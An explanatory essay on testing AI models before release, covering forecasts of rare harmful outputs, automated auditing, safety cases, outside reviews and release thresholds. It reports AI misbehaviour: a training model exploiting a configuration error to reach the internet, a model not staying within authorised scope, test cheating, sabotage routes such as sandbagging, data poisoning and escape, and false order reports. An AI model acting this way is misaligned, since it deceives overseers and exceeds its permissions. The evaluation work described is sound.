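5. **Extend the line.** Among n requests, about one should score in the top 1/n. Setting S to 1/n gives a predicted highest score of −(ln n + b)/a, which the evaluator converts back to a probability.

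In an example with invented numbers, the top 1% of requests in the sample of 1,000 have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. From one request in 100 to one in 1,000, a tenfold increase, the number of zeros in these odds falls by a third, from six to four. Extending the line assumes that each further tenfold increase cuts the number of zeros by another third.

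| Requests | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, however, 100,000 requests will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts. Someone who found that request could repeat it until they got a harmful answer.

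Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly forecast the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method, which fits a curve to the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

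A factor of ten is good accuracy for a risk that nobody has observed, but it means that if the forecast is one in 60, the true risk could be anywhere from one in six to one in 600. A developer can use such a forecast to decide where to look for failures, or to reject a system whose forecast is far above the limit, but it isn't precise enough to settle the decision when the forecast is near the limit.

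The method can fail for several reasons. The ten highest scores vary from sample to sample and may not be extreme enough to show the trend. Jones and colleagues assumed that users send the same mix of requests after release, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. The experiments covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sample, whereas public systems may receive billions of requests. The evaluator also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method doesn't cover the unseen kinds that the Good–Turing rule estimates.

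The computation required is another obstacle. A single harmful sentence is only one of many possible harmful answers, so a realistic test has to sample complete answers. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. Evaluators collect harmful answers from this version, then weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to write it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of finding any harmful answers. But outside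 evaluators usually can't alter a closed model in this way.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, search for similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the prompts pass the danger threshold after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. They used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers, with as few as 200 tests. However, they generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

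OpenAI's replays of past conversations come closer to real use, but Eshra and colleagues point out that they also become less precise as a behaviour becomes rarer. Evaluators therefore often have to choose between a realistic sample with no failures and an artificial one with many.

### What automated auditors add

Automated auditing tools such as Anthropic's Petri can cover many more situations than human testers. The roughly 2,100 transcripts from Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs would be enough for 30 attempts in each of 70 cells of a coverage table. Other tools concentrate on one behaviour at a time. Bloom, for instance, generates scenarios for a behaviour the evaluator specifies, and measures how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is.

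These rates apply only to the scenarios that the tool generates, not to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find a failure too rare for any user to encounter, or miss a common one by testing the wrong scenarios.

More transcripts also don't always add variety. Auditing agents in AuditBench did better when a helper model wrote varied prompts than when they wrote their own. The imaginary company can therefore record how many new kinds of failure appear in each batch of 500 transcripts. If the last batch contains five new kinds, the search is unfinished. If it contains none, the auditor may have found every kind, or it may have stopped trying new approaches. Giving the same job to a different model, or to a person who knows the product, is a simple way to find out which.

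### Days of access

The time available often limits testing more than the statistics do. SecureBio, for example, had four days with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026. If three specialists each read an answer every ten minutes for seven hours a day, they would read 504 answers in four days. If they found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.6%. The 20 days that an independent evaluation often needs would lower that limit to 0.12%. To support a claim of one failure in a million, they would have to read for about 95 years.

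AI graders can remove much of this delay, but they bring back the doubt about scoring. They also can't shorten the test itself. If an agent takes two days to finish a task, testers can fit only two rounds into a four-day window, even if they run many copies in parallel, so they have little chance to learn from one attempt and improve the next.

A few more days of testing can change the conclusion. In Anthropic's week-long public trial of the classifiers in February 2025, four participants succeeded, but none did so in the first five days. The trial tested a safeguard rather than a product awaiting release, but it shows why a report of a test that found no failures should say how long the testers had.

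### Claims that testing can support

Testing before release is good at detecting large effects. When the imaginary company's honesty training cut false reports from 60 in 200 to 2 in 200, chance could not plausibly explain the drop. Tests can also find common failures and regressions (cases where a new version does worse than the old one). The numbers below assume independent, realistic tests and accurate scoring.

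| What the company wants to know | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Does a failure that affects one use in 100 exist? | 300, for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| Has a failure rate risen from 1% to 3%? | About 770 of each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise |
| Has a failure rate risen from 0.01% to 0.03%? | About 78,000 of each version, for the same chance |
| Is the failure rate below one in a million? | 3 million, all clean |

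A company with a good automatic grader could manage the first three, and perhaps the fourth for short conversations. It couldn't manage them for long tasks or for answers that only a specialist can judge. The company can forecast the risk of very rare failures or restrict what the assistant can do, but it can't claim to have tested for those failures.

More tests don't help with uses that nobody has thought of. If a customer connects the assistant to a machine that mixes chemicals, the company has no test sample for that use and can't calculate the 3/n bound. The company can name the uses it tested and block some of the others, but it can infer little about the rest from its test results.

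Slow social effects also can't be tested before release. The company may worry that students who rely on the assistant for a year will become worse at noticing their own mistakes in the laboratory. A one-week trial could measure whether students check the assistant's answers less often by the end, which might be an early sign. But the company can't get a year's evidence in a week by running more copies of the assistant, because the change it wants to measure is in the students.

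## Using the results to decide on release

The imaginary company now has dozens of results about its assistant, some good and some bad, and several cells of the coverage table are still empty. Someone has to use these results to decide whether to release the assistant, restrict it or wait.

Averaging the results would be a mistake. If the assistant passes nine of ten tests but fails the one on disguised requests about viruses, a score of 90% hides the failure that should decide whether to release it. An average also doesn't account for how the results depend on one another. If one faulty AI grader scored six of the tests, all six passes could be wrong for the same reason.

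A safety case instead arranges the results into an argument. Safety-critical industries have historically used this method, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The argument breaks a main claim into sub-claims, each with its own evidence. It also includes reasons the evidence might mislead, called rebuttals, and the developer's reply to each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to decisions about developing an AI system as well as deploying it.

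### A safety case for honest order reports

Suppose the company wants its assistant to place real laboratory orders. Besides the honesty training, the company has written a simple program that compares the assistant's reports with the suppliers' records each night and emails customers a correction if the two disagree. The main claim is that, for every 100,000 orders, an average of at most five customers will believe for more than a day that a failed order went through. These numbers are invented.

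| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 400 of the 100,000 orders fail | Last year's records | New suppliers may be less reliable | Launch with existing suppliers only |
| The assistant gives a false report on at most 1% of failed orders | 3 false reports in 1,000 simulated failures | It may behave differently with real orders | Assume 10% until real orders show otherwise |
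| The nightly check catches at least 90% of false reports | Staff planted 100 false reports and it caught 95 | A supplier's website fault could mislead both the assistant and the check | None yet |

The company can now see how much each sub-claim matters:

| False reports on failed orders | Share the check catches | Customers misled for more than a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 4 |
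| 1% | 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 80% | 8 |

The claim still holds if the training works less well than the tests suggest, or if the nightly check fails completely, but not if both are much weaker than expected. The unanswered rebuttal describes how both could be that weak at once. The company should therefore plant more false reports while a supplier's website is down before it runs another thousand simulated orders.

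*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that AI safety cases typically use. An inability argument is that the model can't do the harmful thing, a control argument is that other measures would prevent the harm, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try. The company can't use an inability argument, since any language model can write "your order went through". The company's training supports an alignment argument, and its nightly check supports a control argument.

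This case covers only false order reports. The company needs separate cases for the biology filter and for any side effects of the honesty training.

### OpenAI's reviews before and after training

The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do harm before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that no reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continue without structured safety documents. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misconduct by models.

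The proposal came during a pause in training at OpenAI. On 20 September, a model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

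On 18 November OpenAI described its safety measures in three stages:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No live internet | Sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers |
| Use by employees | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | The model's own conduct, system safeguards and live monitoring |
| Use by the public | Customers' tasks and data | Measures against misuse and misalignment at scale |

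A company needs different evidence at each stage. During research, the main question is whether the barriers hold. Once employees give the model access to their systems, the company depends much more on how the model behaves, so testing the sandbox is no longer enough.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI also built a control system that can stop further output from a research task within 35 seconds of an instruction. Staff can test this claim by issuing stop instructions at random and timing the response. The system limits damage only after a person or a monitor has noticed a problem. The Insider reports that any task in which a model works as an agent also needs an approved safety justification. OpenAI accepts that its safety-case process will slow releases.

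### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic makes its arguments in published Risk Reports. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, including the model secretly underperforming on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping to run independently, and distorting decisions in major governments.

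METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed each route and four general claims:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
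| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it came too late to help decide whether to release the model.

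The claim METR was uncertain about matters most, because the value of a clean assessment depends on it. METR also marked down three of the eight routes for relying on the same assessment. One weak piece of evidence was supporting several parts of the argument. A diagram or table makes this easier to notice than it is in a long report.

METR doubted the assessment for two reasons. First, the model could probably recognise that the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not investigated in depth how this affected its behaviour. Second, in its own tests of the models' abilities, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways. Such cheating is far from planning a catastrophe, but it suggested that the assessment might have missed other misconduct. Anthropic had also not stated how much misconduct, or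 what kind, would count against its claim.

METR's other major objection was to Anthropic's evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Three of them originally said the model could likely be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so in the final results none of the 16 believed it could be done in that time. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR thought it might also have put pressure on the employees. If Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers, it could not have caught mistakes in the reassuring ones.

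METR asked Anthropic to:

- measure evaluation awareness and its effects
- keep some alignment tests out of all development work
- replace the staff survey with tests that could set an upper limit on the model's abilities
- monitor close to 100% of internal Claude Code use, up from 10%
- try to defeat its own review processes
- use several different language models, and ideally people, for important reviews

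The review also changed the report. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent its first comments two weeks later. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that one test of the model's ability to carry out a hidden task had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

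### Results that companies don't explain

METR could criticise Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had written it down. Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gave examples besides OpenAI's o3 report where developers mostly hadn't written down their arguments. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields. It gave results from six multiple-choice tests, but it gave no human scores for comparison and didn't say what would change its conclusion. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

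Stein-Perlman also argued that weak testing made models look less capable than they were. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because the testing was bad, and said that a systematic analysis wasn't possible from public information.

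No company replied in the discussion below the post. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out abilities that matter in real work, such as long-term memory, but couldn't see why Anthropic then considered one of its models potentially dangerous and another safe. That defence could justify a high threshold, but a developer would still have to state the threshold and explain it. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's reporting had improved by 2026, since METR judged that there was sufficient information behind every claim it assessed. METR still found too few predictions that a test could prove wrong.

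### Thresholds and the people who apply them

Companies write documents called safety frameworks that set out how they will make these decisions. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI recommend that each framework pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. At the imaginary company, the rule might be that if the unprotected assistant usefully answers more than 20% of the virus questions, no more than 5% of disguised attempts may succeed with the safeguards on. The assistant answered 75%, so the company must meet the 5% limit before releasing it.

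Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", and seven had no documented role for internal audit.

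The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgment. But a vague framework is a problem even at a careful company, because outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". It also illustrates how responsibility is usually divided. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Google DeepMind gives this work to internal councils, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

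OpenAI applied its thresholds in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. It was also preparing a new version of the framework, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Revising a framework as a model approaches its limits may be sensible, since the company has learned something. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell an improvement from a weaker standard, so a developer should publish what it changed and why.

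Competition can also weaken thresholds. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, according to The Decoder. If every company did this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common thresholds instead, with each company showing that its safeguards are adequate before a model crosses one. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the figures are hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

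### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026 OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. ITPro also reported this problem. If told to reorder gloves, a laboratory assistant with this fault might cancel another laboratory's order to free up the stock.

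Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership has the final say on the safeguards a model needs. In this case, a safety test stopped a planned launch despite strong commercial pressure, although OpenAI was also under unusual public scrutiny at the time. By contrast, good scores outweighed the testers' doubts in the GPT-4o decision in 2025.

The decision is less useful as a precedent. To apply the same standard to another model, someone would need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, how serious the consequences were and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. The phrase "did not reliably stay within scope" includes none of this information. A developer that stops a release should publish the threshold and the result, just as it should when a model passes.

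### What outside reviewers need

Outside review is informative only if the reviewers have enough access, have time to follow up on what they find, and can publish an unwelcome conclusion. These conditions vary a great deal between reviews. The table compares METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report with Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

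| Condition | METR and Anthropic | Apollo Research and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The unredacted report, a draft internal critique and answers to questions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus approved employees |
| Time | About three weeks | Four months, with a team of six |
| Redactions | Anthropic could remove sensitive information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
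| Publication | Anthropic could veto the whole review | Two reports planned |

A company's power to veto publication of a review is a serious weakness even if the company never uses it. If developers can block critical reviews, readers may see only the favourable ones. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact parts of a review but not block it.

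Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The scope of a review matters as much as its terms. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misconduct in a single training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks much like contract work.

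Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and know what such an inquiry needs, though they may have a grievance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, which should help if a reviewer and the company disagree.

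The imaginary company can't give a reviewer four months to test every update before release. It could instead show the reviewer the safety case, ask which sub-claim looks weakest, and provide whatever access the reviewer needs to test that sub-claim before the release.

### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

The law already requires some of this work. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can show they comply by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

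California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. What counts as a violation is legally unclear. The rule could also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since a developer is less likely to violate a promise that it "may consider" a pause. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices match the European and Californian requirements.

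Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI says its new outside assessments support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. This is some evidence that the accord affects what companies do, but a company that dropped its assessments would mainly risk embarrassment.

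Under all of these arrangements, a developer still has to decide whether a particular system is safe enough. A company can publish and follow a framework whose limits are too loose.

### Releasing in stages and reopening the decision

The imaginary company set its thresholds when it wrote its success claims. Before it sees the final results, it should also name a person who can stop the launch and who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. If a result misses its threshold, the company can repair the system, remove the affected feature or delay the launch. If it changes the threshold instead, it should record the old one, the new one and the reason.

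It can then release the assistant in stages and use each stage to check an assumption in the safety case. The company assumed that the assistant might falsely report as many as 10% of real failed orders. About one order in 250 fails, so it can work out how many orders it needs to check this:

| Stage | Orders | Failed orders expected | 95% upper limit on false reports, if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
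| A few laboratories | 7,500 | 30 | 9.5% |
| One region | 25,000 | 100 | 3.0% |
| All existing customers | 100,000 | 400 | 0.7% |

A trial of 1,000 orders would produce only about four failures, far too few to test the assumption. During the first stage, staff should compare all 30 or so failed orders with the suppliers' records by hand, so that the result doesn't depend on the nightly check. The participating laboratories should also resemble later customers. If they all use the most reliable supplier, the limits in the table won't apply to orders from other suppliers.

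A staged release is much less informative about deliberate misuse. A small group of known laboratories probably includes nobody trying to make a weapon, so a first month without attempted misuse would be no evidence that the biology filter works. To test the filter, the company has to keep paying people to attack it.

The company should also decide which events will reopen the decision, and what it will do first:

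| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| Two false reports in the first stage | Stop automatic ordering and find the cause |
| A new jailbreak that works on most of the virus questions | Restrict biology answers until a repair passes new tests |
| The nightly check misses a planted false report during a website fault | Have staff confirm every order with that supplier |
| A similar system at another company causes serious harm | Look for the same cause in the company's own system |

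The signals must be specific enough for staff to recognise under pressure. If the signal were "a serious incident", staff would argue about whether an incident was serious, much as OpenAI's staff had to decide how to interpret an early alert before the Hugging Face breach. The company should rehearse at least one response, because an instruction to stop automatic ordering is useless if nobody on duty has permission to stop it.

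The company should retest after every later change, but it won't always need to repeat every test. The safety case shows which evidence each change affects. A new supplier affects the number of failed orders and possibly the nightly check. New wording in the assistant's standing instructions could affect how honestly the assistant reports orders and how it handles other requests. After further training, the company should rerun the tests for every claim that depends on the model's behavior.

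If the company replaces the model with a more capable one, it can keep the structure of the argument but should treat the old results as out of date. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For example, the new assistant might report failed orders more honestly but also learn to cancel and replace them without asking. The old safety case would have no claim about that, so the company would have to add one and test it before the new model places an order.
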